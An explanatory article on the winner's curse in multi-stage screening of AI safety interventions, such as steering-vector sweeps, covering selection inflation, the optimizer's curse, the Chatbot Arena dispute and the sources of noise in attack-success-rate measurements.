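# The winner's curse in multi-stage screening of AI safety interventions

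## How safety interventions are screened

The winner's curse is the tendency for the option that scores best on noisy measurements to be worse than its score suggests. In AI safety research, it arises when a team looks for a change that makes a language model safer. Such a change is called an intervention, and it might be a filter on the model's inputs, a recipe for further training or an adjustment to the model's internal workings. Each idea comes in many variants. The team runs a quick test on dozens of them, keeps the best few, measures those again and publishes a figure for the winner. The winner was probably good, but it was probably also lucky, and that luck can inflate the published figure.

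The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil business. In 1971, the Atlantic Richfield petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little, year after year, on the offshore leases they won at auction. A tract holds the same oil whoever drills it, so the bidders differ mainly in their estimates. If the estimates are right on average, the highest one is too high, and the company that made it tends to win the lease. The problem gets worse with more bidders, because a larger group is more likely to include one whose estimate is far too high.

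Geneticists and epidemiologists later adopted the name. A genome-wide study tests a vast number of genetic markers and reports those that pass a strict threshold, and the reported effects tend to shrink when researchers repeat the study. In a safety experiment, the variants correspond to the bidders, and people who rely on the published figure expect too much from the selected variant. The curse is sometimes mild. If one bidder has more use for the item than anyone else, the highest bid need not be a mistake. Likewise, a variant that is far better than its rivals wins on merit, and luck adds little to its measured effect.

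### One idea, many settings

Steering vectors show how quickly one idea turns into dozens of variants. A language model works through text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and at each layer it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, the activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, a direction, which researchers add to the activations while the model runs. They do not retrain anything. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, write the operation as

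*h*′ = *h* + *m* · *v*

where *h* is the activation at the chosen layer, *v* the steering vector and *m* its strength. To build *v*, they take pairs of prompts that differ only in the final answer letter, one letter standing for a behaviour and the other for its opposite, and average the difference in activations. A positive *m* should then give more of the behaviour and a negative *m* less.

The formula doesn't specify which layer to use or how large to make *m*, and the best values vary by behaviour and model, so researchers sweep over combinations of the two. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried 22 layers at five strengths each, or 110 steered runs per behaviour on each model. With five behaviours and three models, the total was 1,650 runs.

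Other choices multiply the list further. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered a model back toward honesty or compassion after a malicious instruction had pushed it away. Their main model has 80 layers, and they compared three rules for applying the vector, one with five strengths and two with seven each. Combining every layer with every strength gives 1,520 settings for honesty and the same number for compassion. They also compared steering the whole text with steering only the model's answer, which would double the count.

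A researcher can also steer individual attention heads, the components inside a layer that carry information between words. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, did this to make a model write code with fewer security holes. For each type of flaw, they tried 45 settings: the top 16, 32, 64 or 128 heads under two different rankings at five strengths, plus one whole layer at the same five strengths. They then added a second vector with its own heads and strengths. Researchers also have to choose how to compute the vector. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) searches four steering methods and 51 combinations of method and strength per model, with the layer already fixed.

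To save the compute that a sweep of this size takes, Hundia and colleagues ranked layers by how cleanly the training examples separate along the steering direction, which they could calculate without steering the model, and then ran only the top three layers. In multiple-choice tests this took 15 runs instead of 110 and recovered a median of 97% of the improvement that the full sweep found. The median gap in accuracy was 0.02, or one of the 50 test questions. Testing fewer layers also leaves fewer chances for one to come out best by luck.

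### What a run measures

Teams often compare variants by their attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts on which the model complies. Li and colleagues send a model 100 harmful requests and have a second language model label each answer as safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible. They drop the incomprehensible answers and take the jailbroken share of the rest. With 100 prompts, one changed answer moves the rate by about one percentage point.

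The effect size is how much an intervention changes the score, here in percentage points, and it depends on the baseline. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) found that steering a 7-billion-parameter model toward traits such as self-awareness raised its average attack success rate from 24.5% to 35.0%. After they removed the harmful component from the steering vectors, the rate was 15.7%. This repair lowered the rate by 19.3 points compared with the steered model and by 8.8 points compared with the original model.

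Scores also move when nobody has changed the intervention. A seed is the number that fixes one source of randomness in a run, which may lie in pretraining, in fine-tuning or in the sampling of answers. A new seed usually gives a somewhat different score. The true effect is the average change that the intervention would show over unlimited fresh seeds and test prompts. Nobody ever observes it. A team has only an estimate from a few seeds and a limited set of prompts, and the standard error is the typical distance between that estimate and the true effect. For an average over *n* seeds it is

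standard error = standard deviation between seeds / √*n*

where the standard deviation is the typical spread of single-seed scores around their mean. If that spread is 6 points and the team runs 3 seeds, the standard error is 6/√3, or about 3.5 points. Halving it takes 12 seeds and four times the compute. The formula covers only the noise that changes from seed to seed. A small, fixed set of prompts adds an error of its own, and more seeds do not remove it.

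The winner's curse, also called selection inflation, is the expected amount by which a selected variant's reported effect exceeds its true effect. Selection causes this excess. For a variant that the team picked in advance, upward and downward errors cancel out on average.

### From a sweep to a published figure

A team with many variants and a limited budget usually works in stages. The first stage, called the screen, compares all the variants using few resources on each. A pass rule, such as "keep the best eight", determines the shortlist. The team then tests the shortlist more carefully, perhaps in two rounds, and reports the winner's effect in the paper. A later test counts as a confirmation only if the team has already chosen the variant and measures it on fresh data, meaning seeds and test prompts that were not used in any earlier selection.

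*Topological Steering* (2026) chose its final configuration roughly as follows. The researchers drew a large batch of random configurations, ran each one once, ranked them by a statistic computed from the activations, and kept the top fraction. They then used the remaining configurations to generate answers to harmful prompts, had automatic classifiers judge the answers, and picked the final configuration based on those judgments. They froze it for later evaluation. They had therefore selected twice on noisy measurements before the evaluation, the first time using a single run per configuration.

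Some searches test a few widely spaced settings and then finer ones around the best, instead of steadily eliminating candidates. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) did this in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They steered writing style, which is not a safety property, but the same procedure can be used for safety interventions. They tested ten combinations of layer and strength on five questions each, then up to eleven finer strengths around the best one. Five questions provide little evidence for choosing a setting, though they call the scores on the tuning tasks a "best case scenario" and also test the vectors on different writing tasks.

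Outside safety, *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks* (2026), a study of networks that learn from graphs, uses a "screen-then-confirm" protocol. The researchers screened each configuration with one seed, then retrained the best one from scratch on five. They number their seeds from 0 throughout, so the screening seed is apparently one of the five. Retraining at full length makes it a different run, but under a strict reading of "fresh", the confirmation would use seeds 1 to 5.

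It matters a good deal whether the reported number comes from the same data used to pick the winner. Hundia and colleagues chose their settings on 50 validation questions and reported accuracy on 50 others. Yan and Yao chose the settings for their main results on the evaluation questions, and say that these results show what the method is capable of, not how to deploy it. They then chose settings again using separate data. For faulty certificate checks, one type of flaw, their combined score for safety and correctness rose 17.2 points with settings chosen on the evaluation questions and 11.0 points with settings chosen on separate data. For unsafe deserialization, another type, both procedures led to the same setting and the same gain of 73.3 points. Choosing on the evaluation questions could hardly have produced the smaller gain, since it selects the setting that scores best on the same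 questions used to measure both gains.

Herbster and colleagues argue that a small test set is enough for the sweep, because the differences between layers are large compared with the noise at any one setting. That seems right for ruling out bad layers, but the argument is weaker for the final choice among settings near the top. Two of their three methods reached honesty scores of 77 and 75 at the same layer, each with a margin of nearly 3 points either way, so the scores don't show which method is better.

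### Why the early stages are small

Researchers keep the first screen small mainly to save compute. Herbster and colleagues tested honesty on 112 scenarios in each of 1,520 settings, using one seed. This required about 170,000 answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, each graded by a 120-billion-parameter judge. Ten seeds would have required 1.7 million answers, most of them from settings that a one-seed screen could already rule out.

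Training takes even more compute. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested defences against emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. It used five seeds, each of which required another round of fine-tuning on models such as GPT-4.1 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

Researchers can screen many more runs when each one takes very little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on 100 seeds per design. It kept the seed with the lowest error on validation data and reported that seed's error on separate test data. Doing the same with sixty fine-tuned language models would take too much compute.

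A small screen is often a sensible use of a budget, because most variants are poor and a rough measurement is good enough to drop them. That measurement is much less reliable as an estimate of how good the remaining variants are.

### A pipeline with fixed numbers

A hypothetical team has a steering vector that should lower a model's attack success rate. It tries the vector at every combination of 12 layers and five strengths, which makes 60 variants. The seed for each run fixes the sampling of the model's answers. For every variant, the attack success rate has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across seeds, which represents all the noise in a run. The team has measured the unsteered model so often that it knows the baseline exactly. An effect is the drop in attack success rate from that baseline, so larger effects are better.

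The team runs every variant on 3 seeds and keeps the best eight. It then runs those eight on 5 fresh seeds, keeps the one that does best on those 5, and runs it on 10 more fresh seeds.

| Stage | Variants | Fresh seeds per variant | Runs | Standard error per variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 60 | 3 | 180 | 6/√3 ≈ 3.5 points |
| Shortlist | 8 | 5 | 40 | 6/√5 ≈ 2.7 points |
| Final test | 1 | 10 | 10 | 6/√10 ≈ 1.9 points |

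The whole search takes 230 runs, whereas running ten seeds for each of the 60 variants would have taken 600. But with fewer runs, two variants with the same true effect will typically score about 5 points apart in the screen, so a variant's place among the best eight depends partly on chance.

By the end, the team has three averages for the winning steering vector, from 3, 5 and 10 seeds, and could also pool all 18, but it will report only one number. By how many points, if any, does that number overstate the vector's effect on new seeds?

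## Why the best of many measured variants is overestimated

The average from the first 3 seeds is the simplest of the team's numbers to analyse, because only one round of selection lies behind it. Each variant's measured effect has two parts:

*x* = *t* + *e*

A variant's score *x* is its true effect *t* plus noise *e*. The noise averages zero for a variant picked in advance, and its typical size in the screen is about 3.5 points. The team picks the variant with the highest *x*. That variant's score exceeds its true effect by its own *e*, so the winner's curse is the average *e* of whichever variant scores highest.

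Suppose the steering vector does nothing at any layer or strength. Every true effect *t* is then zero, and the winner is the variant with the largest noise *e*. The largest *e* is at least as large as the first variant's *e*, and usually larger. Since the first variant's *e* averages zero, the largest must average more than zero. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for language models competing on a public leaderboard. With independent and equally good candidates, the bias vanishes only if there is a single candidate or no noise.

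We can estimate the bias by assuming that the noise is normally distributed and independent across variants. If a single noise term has probability *F* of staying below some level, all *K* of them stay below it with probability *F* to the power *K*. A single variant's measured effect has a 1.1% chance of exceeding its true effect by more than 2.27 standard errors, but with 60 variants, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The average of the largest noise term is slightly higher, at 2.32 standard errors.

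| Variants | Average of the largest noise term, in standard errors | In points, with 3 seeds per variant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.3 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 7.1 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.7 |

A team that screens 60 settings of a useless steering vector should expect the best one to appear to cut the attack success rate by about 8 points. This overestimate grows slowly after the first few variants, and going from 10 to 100 adds only about one standard error. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) derives an upper bound on the overestimate. For *K* independent, equally noisy variants, the bound is √(2 ln *K*) standard errors, or 2.9 for 60 variants. It holds for any noise whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

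### When some variants really work

Suppose instead that the true effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, so some settings make the model safer and others less safe. The variance of the true effects is 3² = 9 and the variance of the noise is 6²/3 = 12, so the measured scores have a variance of 21 and a standard deviation of about 4.6. The best of 60 such scores is on average 2.32 standard deviations above zero, or 10.6 points.

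True effects account for 9/21, or 43%, of the variance in scores. If true effects and noise both follow bell curves, then on average 43% of the winner's score is real. The variant that scored 10.6 points therefore has an expected true effect of about 4.6 points, with the other 6 due to luck.

Selecting was still worthwhile. A variant picked at random would have had an average effect of zero, and the team found one worth 4.6 points, although its estimate was more than twice the true effect. Gelman (2026) similarly writes in *The optimizer's curse* that the optimizer's decisions may be fine even though a naive estimate of what they will yield is too optimistic.

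In Gelman's example, someone picks the better-looking of two options in each of several situations, then averages the expected payoffs of the chosen options to value the whole plan. Averaging usually cancels errors, but the estimates for the chosen options tend to be too high, so their average does too. A safety team would get the same upward bias if it chose the best layer separately for each of ten behaviours and then averaged the ten winning scores.

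### The optimizer's curse

The name in Gelman's title comes from a 2006 decision analysis paper about executives who follow their analysts' best-looking recommendation and are then disappointed. The argument assumes only that each estimate is right on average, given the option's true value, and that the decision-maker takes the highest estimate at face value. The bell curves and independence assumed in the calculation above help to work out the size of the effect, but the upward bias does not depend on them.

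The main illustration in *The Optimizer's Curse* has three options with equally spaced true values, each measured with a standard error of 1. The disappointment is the average amount by which the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the illustration in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after a consultant noticed an error in their simulation.

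| Distance between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

At a distance of 1, the decision-maker picks the right option almost three times in four but still overestimates its effect by half a standard error. A team that is confident it has found the best layer may therefore still be overestimating that layer's effect. At a distance of 3, the overestimate nearly disappears because the best option is picked whether or not measurement error favors it.

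Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy, which is to pull each estimate toward a prior expectation before choosing.

### What changes the size

Four changes to the set-up of the running example give quite different results. Each row below makes only one of these changes, and each figure is rounded separately.

| Screen | Winner's score | Winner's true effect | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 variants, 3 seeds, true effects with standard deviation 3 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
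| 10 variants | 7.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 12 seeds per variant | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| True effects with standard deviation 6 | 16.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| Half of the noise variance common to all variants | 9.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Testing fewer variants reduces the inflation, but it also gives the team a worse steering vector. Luck makes up 57% of the winner's score whether the team tries 10 variants or 60. Using 12 seeds per variant instead of 3 raises the winner's true effect from 4.6 to 6.0 points and cuts the inflation by two-thirds, but it requires 720 runs instead of 180. The team should expect a winning score of 8.0 points with 12 seeds and real differences between variants, but also with 3 seeds and a vector that does nothing, so the score alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

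The winner's curse is smaller when the variants' true effects are more spread out, because the winner needs less luck to win. The curse is largest when every variant is equally good, since the winner's noise is then the largest in the batch. Only the spread among the variants the team tests matters. In a fine sweep around one good setting, neighbouring layers and strengths often have nearly the same true effect, so noise decides their order.

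Only noise that differs between variants contributes to the winner's curse. Correlated noise moves all the variants' measured effects up or down together, so it doesn't help any of them win. Variants share noise when a team tests them all on the same small set of prompts and the set turns out to be easy, or when every effect is a difference from the same noisy baseline. This shared error can still make the reported effect wrong, but it is as likely to lower the figure as to raise it.

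Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimated the correction needed when a company privately tests several versions of a model and submits the best. In their scenarios, 27 correlated versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. The range is wide because the correlation is hard to estimate. They fine-tuned five versions of a small open model and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 mathematics problems. Across all the questions, the versions' right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.46 for the leaderboard score, a plain average of the two tests, because the smaller mathematics test contributed 91% of the noise in that average and the versions agreed much less on it. When Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the general-knowledge test, instead of single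 questions, as the randomly sampled units, the correlation for the leaderboard score rose to 0.92.

A safety score that averages several kinds of attack could have the same problem. If one kind has only 30 prompts, it may cause most of the noise, and high overall agreement between variants would then make the score seem more reliable than it is.

Variants with noisier scores rank first more often than their true effects justify. Suppose the vector does nothing, and the team runs half of its 60 variants on 3 seeds and the other half on 12. The best of the 3-seed group will average 7.1 points and the best of the 12-seed group 3.5, so the overall winner will usually come from the group measured less precisely. Noise can also differ between variants run on the same number of seeds. With 100 independent prompts, an attack success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points from the prompts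 alone, against about 2 points for a rate near 5%. Similarly, a training recipe that produces very different models from seed to seed is more likely to rank first by chance than a stable one.

### A measurement on prompts

These calculations rest on assumptions about noise, but *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measures the inflation for prompts. A developer writes or generates many candidate instructions for a task, tries each on a small set of examples, keeps the best and reports its accuracy on those same examples. This is similar to a steering sweep, except that the developer varies instructions instead of layers and strengths.

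The study covers three text-classification tasks and two small open models. The researchers recorded in tables whether the model answered each test item correctly with each prompt, so they could repeat the selection many times without running the model again. They varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and the number of test items from 20 to 200. The inflation grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of items, as the theory predicts. With 100 prompts and 100 items, on a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective, the winning prompt's measured accuracy was 8.8 percentage points too high. In all three tasks, repeating the selection from the tables also reproduced the inflation from a live search, in which an algorithm repeatedly generated new prompts from the best earlier ones.

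Prompts for the same task tend to succeed and fail on the same items. By the study's estimate, its pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model were the most correlated, far more than handwritten prompts or paraphrases. Having fewer effectively independent prompts should reduce the overestimate, although the abstract describes the correlation as making the bias worse than in the textbook case.

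The effective count of three or four is also hard to reconcile with the measured inflation of 9 points. An accuracy measured on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, and the best of three or four independent candidates exceeds its true value by about one standard error or less, so the inflation should be at most about 5 points. The effective count is still good evidence that the prompts were strongly correlated, but using it in the formula for the largest of *K* noise terms would be risky. The directly measured inflation is more useful, and it is at least as large as many of the improvements reported from prompt tuning.

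### Three quantities that share a name

"Too high" can mean too high compared with the variant that the team chose, or compared with the best variant that it could have chosen. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two, and add a third quantity for the cost of choosing wrongly:

- The selective winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true effect.
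- The global winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the true effect of the best variant on the list.
- Regret is the true effect of the best variant minus the true effect of the winner.

The selective curse therefore equals the global curse plus regret. In the running example, the best of the 60 true effects averages 2.32 × 3, or about 7.0 points. The winner's measured effect is 10.6 points and its true effect is 4.6. The selective curse is 6.1 points, of which 3.7 are global curse and 2.4 are regret.

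The selective curse matters most when someone plans to deploy the winner and wants to know how it will perform. Regret matters for judging the choice itself, and it depends only on which variant the team picked, not on its estimated score. The global curse concerns how good the best available variant is, which might interest someone deciding whether the line of research is promising.

These are easy to confuse, and the figures that Smith and Winkler had to withdraw are probably an example. Their simulation apparently compared the winner's estimate with the best option's true value instead of the winner's own. For a distance of 1 between true values, their original paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22, but the correct value is 0.54. A direct calculation of the global curse for the same case gives 0.22, and the original figure also matches the global curse at a distance of 2.

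Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with various effect sizes and found no correction that did best for every goal. They recommend choosing a treatment by its uncorrected average, which uses all the data. Those averages estimated the chosen treatment's value well only when the treatments differed a lot. But a correction can add so much variance that the experimenter can no longer tell whether the winner beats the existing default.

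### Neighbouring problems

Several better-known problems also make published results look too good, and they call for different remedies.

The winner's curse is most closely related to regression to the mean. Any extreme score, high or low, tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. If the team reran the worst variant from its screen, that variant would probably do better the second time. The winner's curse is the same effect at the top of the list, where it does harm because people report the top score.

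Publication bias involves selection between studies. Journals and authors prefer striking results, so the published record is more favourable than the full set of experiments. The winner's curse involves much the same arithmetic, but it can affect a team that publishes every score from its screen if the team quotes the winner's score as the expected effect.

Overfitting means that a method has adapted to the particular data used to build or test it. In the simplest form of the winner's curse, nothing adapts, because the 60 variants are fixed before the first run and one scores high by luck. The two can overlap, however. When a team picks settings by their scores on a fixed set of prompts, statisticians sometimes call the result overfitting in model selection. Singh and colleagues found a clearer case of overfitting when they fine-tuned a model on data from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.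 As they raised the share of that data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from the same source rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Testing on new questions from the same source would remove the winner's curse, but it would not have exposed this overfitting.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Even a perfectly accurate score can fail to measure what matters. For example, a steering vector strong enough to turn every answer into gibberish would reduce the attack success rate to zero on every seed. Running more seeds fixes the winner's curse, but it would not show that the model's answers had become useless.

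### Can the effect be negligible?

A 2025 dispute about Chatbot Arena was about this question. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical procedure, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the votes into a score for each model. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points to slightly under 52%.

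Singh and colleagues found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the Arena and published only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of versions with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of versions grew. Their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in its summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text.

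They also ran a small test on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two versions that did differ scored 1059 and 1097.

The Arena's operators rejected the conclusion. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they put the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks toward zero as new votes come in. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation with real Arena data in which 50 identical submissions received nearly the same score. In the note, they also object that the critics' simulation produced the 100-point figure by drawing random numbers with a spread the critics had chosen themselves, and that it mixed up real differences between versions with the noise in their measured scores. The operators argue that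 helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job.

The table of largest noise terms gives the spread that each estimate assumed, and these spreads differ widely. The best of 50 equal candidates exceeds the truth by 2.25 standard errors, so an 11-point boost implies a standard error of about 5 points. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a spread of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 points from 10 versions implies about 65. The operators counted only the noise in the votes, while the critics' figure also included differences in quality, which produce a real gain when a company selects the best version.

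If the true spread between versions is 27 points and the noise is 5, the winner's curse accounts for less than 2 of the 50 points. On the narrow question of inflated estimates, the operators seem right for models with thousands of votes.

The experiment with two identical submissions is compatible with this. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of 10 or 11 if these are the usual 95% intervals. Two equally good models would then differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. A company that kept the better of the two scores would gain about 6 points on average from noise alone, and more with more submissions. Overlapping intervals are expected when luck decides the winner, so they do not rule out this gain, although LMArena cites them as a reason not to worry.

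The critics also argued that a company that can try 27 versions and publish one has an unfair advantage over a competitor that submits only once, even if every score is exact. A weaker family of models could then outrank a stronger one. The operators replied that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows. They also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, they would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

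The Arena's defence is much weaker for a small safety screen. In the operators' figures, the noise is small compared with any plausible spread between versions, but in the running example the noise is 3.5 points and the spread of true effects is 3, so luck contributes more than half of the winner's score. The Arena also keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and these gradually outweigh the votes used to select it. A published screening score gets no such correction unless someone runs the variant again.

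## What a seed varies and how far safety scores move

The running example assumes a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. In real safety experiments, the noise has at least five sources, and a new seed usually changes only one or two of them.

Pretraining starts from random weights and goes through its data in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different base models. Fine-tuning adds its own random order of examples. The finished model then picks its words partly at random, and a higher temperature setting makes it pick less likely words more often. The score also depends on which test prompts the team chose and which language model judges the answers, since another judge would label some of them differently.

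Suppose a team tests an intervention on *B* base models from separate pretraining runs, with *F* fine-tuning seeds on each. It collects *A* answers from every resulting model to each of *P* prompts and has *J* judges label them. If the sources act independently, the variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, is roughly

*V*(pretraining)/*B* + *V*(fine-tuning)/(*B* · *F*) + *V*(prompts)/*P* + *V*(answers)/(*B* · *F* · *P* · *A*) + *V*(judge)/*J*

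where each *V* is the variance from one source. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a fuller formula for the testing part, with extra terms for combinations such as a judge that is lenient on particular prompts.

In a steering experiment on a single model, *B* and *F* are both 1, and each new sampling seed raises only *A*, which shrinks the answer term but not the prompt or judge terms. The running example avoids this problem by treating every run as if it also drew new prompts.

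### The luck of the prompts

Take 100 randomly chosen prompts and an attack success rate of 30%. If the model answers each prompt once, the standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points

This figure includes variation from both the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise. How the 4.6 points divide between the two depends on how consistently the model responds to the same prompt. The table shows three models that all comply 30% of the time.

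| Behaviour over all possible prompts | Standard error from answers, 1 seed | Standard error from prompts | Total, 1 seed | Total, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always complies with 30% of prompts, never with the rest | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Always complies with 20%, half the time with another 20%, never with the rest | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Complies with every prompt 30% of the time | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

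In the middle case, a team that ran ten seeds on the same 100 prompts would see its scores have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. It might then report a standard error of 2.2/√10, or 0.7 points, when the real one is 4.1. Running one seed on 400 prompts would reduce the real standard error to 2.3 points and require only 400 answers instead of 1,000.

Scores from very small prompt sets are almost uninformative. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, tested defences against harmful fine-tuning on ten prompts. They trained and attacked one configuration twice and got refusal rates of 20% and 40%. With ten prompts, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%. Akram and colleagues sensibly do not treat the gap between defences at 50% and 20% as established.

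Comparing two variants on the same prompts removes the noise they share. Wang considers a coding test with 164 problems and two models that each solve about half. If the comparison ignores that both models faced the same problems, one must lead by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging many answers to each problem lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Across many model pairs, Wang found that sampling answers typically added more noise to these paired differences than the choice of questions did. Extra seeds are therefore useful for ranking variants, even when they barely improve the estimate of the winner's own rate.

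Pairing does not remove luck that favours only one variant. A steering vector may win the screen because the 100 prompts happen to include many that it handles well. If the team then reruns the same prompts with fresh seeds, the vector benefits again, and the second score seems to confirm the first. A confirmation run therefore needs fresh prompts as well as fresh seeds.

### Sampling the answers again

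Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters at four temperatures, with five sampling seeds at each. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. Some of this variation comes from mixing temperatures. When only the seed varied, the share for Llama 3.1 8B was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

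Flips move the average score less than these numbers suggest, because they mostly cancel out. If the result on 24% of the prompts were a coin toss and the result on the rest never changed, the attack success rate would have a standard deviation between seeds of 0.8 points on 876 prompts and 2.4 points on 100. Flips matter more for claims about a single prompt, which is Larsen's main concern. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the majority label from all 20 runs 92.5% of the time.

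The amount of noise also depends on what the prompts ask for. Larsen sorted them by keyword and found that 89% of the copyright requests were highly unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of those about self-harm. A test set full of borderline requests will therefore give noisier scores than a set of the same size full of flagrant ones.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the noise, even though the model should then always pick the likeliest word. Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical text on all five seeds for only 18% of the prompts, probably because of rounding differences in the GPU's arithmetic. The judge also added some noise, giving mixed labels to identical answers for 9 of the 154 prompts where all five answers matched.

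### Fine-tuning again

For a defence that involves training, a new seed can mean a newly trained model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, five times for each combination, changing only the seed. They sent each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model from one seed fulfilled 73% of the requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%.

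That 9-point range may overstate the seed's effect. It is the widest of 20 ranges, one for each combination of model, dataset and length of training, and at this temperature it also includes variation from sampling the answers. Sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2 points on 440 prompts, so the widest of 20 ranges could come close to 9 points by chance. Their runs at temperature 0, where they attribute the remaining variation to the fine-tuning seed, are better evidence.

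The clearest measurement of training noise comes from outside safety research. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. Accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. Every gain they had previously credited to better data or a better recipe was smaller than this range.

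Kirouane and Petrocheilos put training noise at roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points from testing on 1,000 items. They seem to be comparing the full range between seeds with a margin of error. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is about two and a half times that. Either way, an error bar based only on the number of test items would have left out most of the noise. But the model reasoned in the same language on all three seeds, so a noise level measured for one score may be quite wrong for another.

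Training noise and prompt noise can also be hard to separate. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained each method with three seeds and tested it against several attacks. Scores varied more between seeds on attacks with 40 prompts than on those with about 400, which the paper attributes partly to the smaller prompt sets. Models trained with different seeds respond differently to particular prompts, and these differences average out less over 40 prompts than over 400.

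A comparison also needs several seeds for each method. *HARC* (2026) retrained its defence on three seeds and found that its conclusions held, but it ran each competing method on only one. If both methods vary equally between seeds, the standard error of the difference is 1.15 times the standard deviation between seeds. With three seeds for each method, it would be 0.82 times.

### Pretraining again

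Almost nobody repeats pretraining to test a safety method, because it takes so much compute. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) could use repeated pretraining runs because another group had already released models pretrained on 25 data recipes with three seeds each. A data recipe is a choice of source texts and how to filter and mix them. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 one-billion-parameter base models the same safety training with two post-training seeds, producing 150 models. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past the model's refusals.

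They split the variance in the models' mean non-refusal rate, which is close to an attack success rate, into three parts. The data recipe accounted for 49%, the base model within a recipe for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The 95% intervals are wide, at 12% to 70%, 16% to 59% and 11% to 37%, so the order of the three is uncertain. Still, about half of the variance was between models with the same pretraining data and safety training.

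A single model's rate had a standard error of 3.4 points as an estimate of its recipe's average. The recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so comparing recipes using one model each was unreliable and gave the opposite order from the full set of models in 23% of cases.

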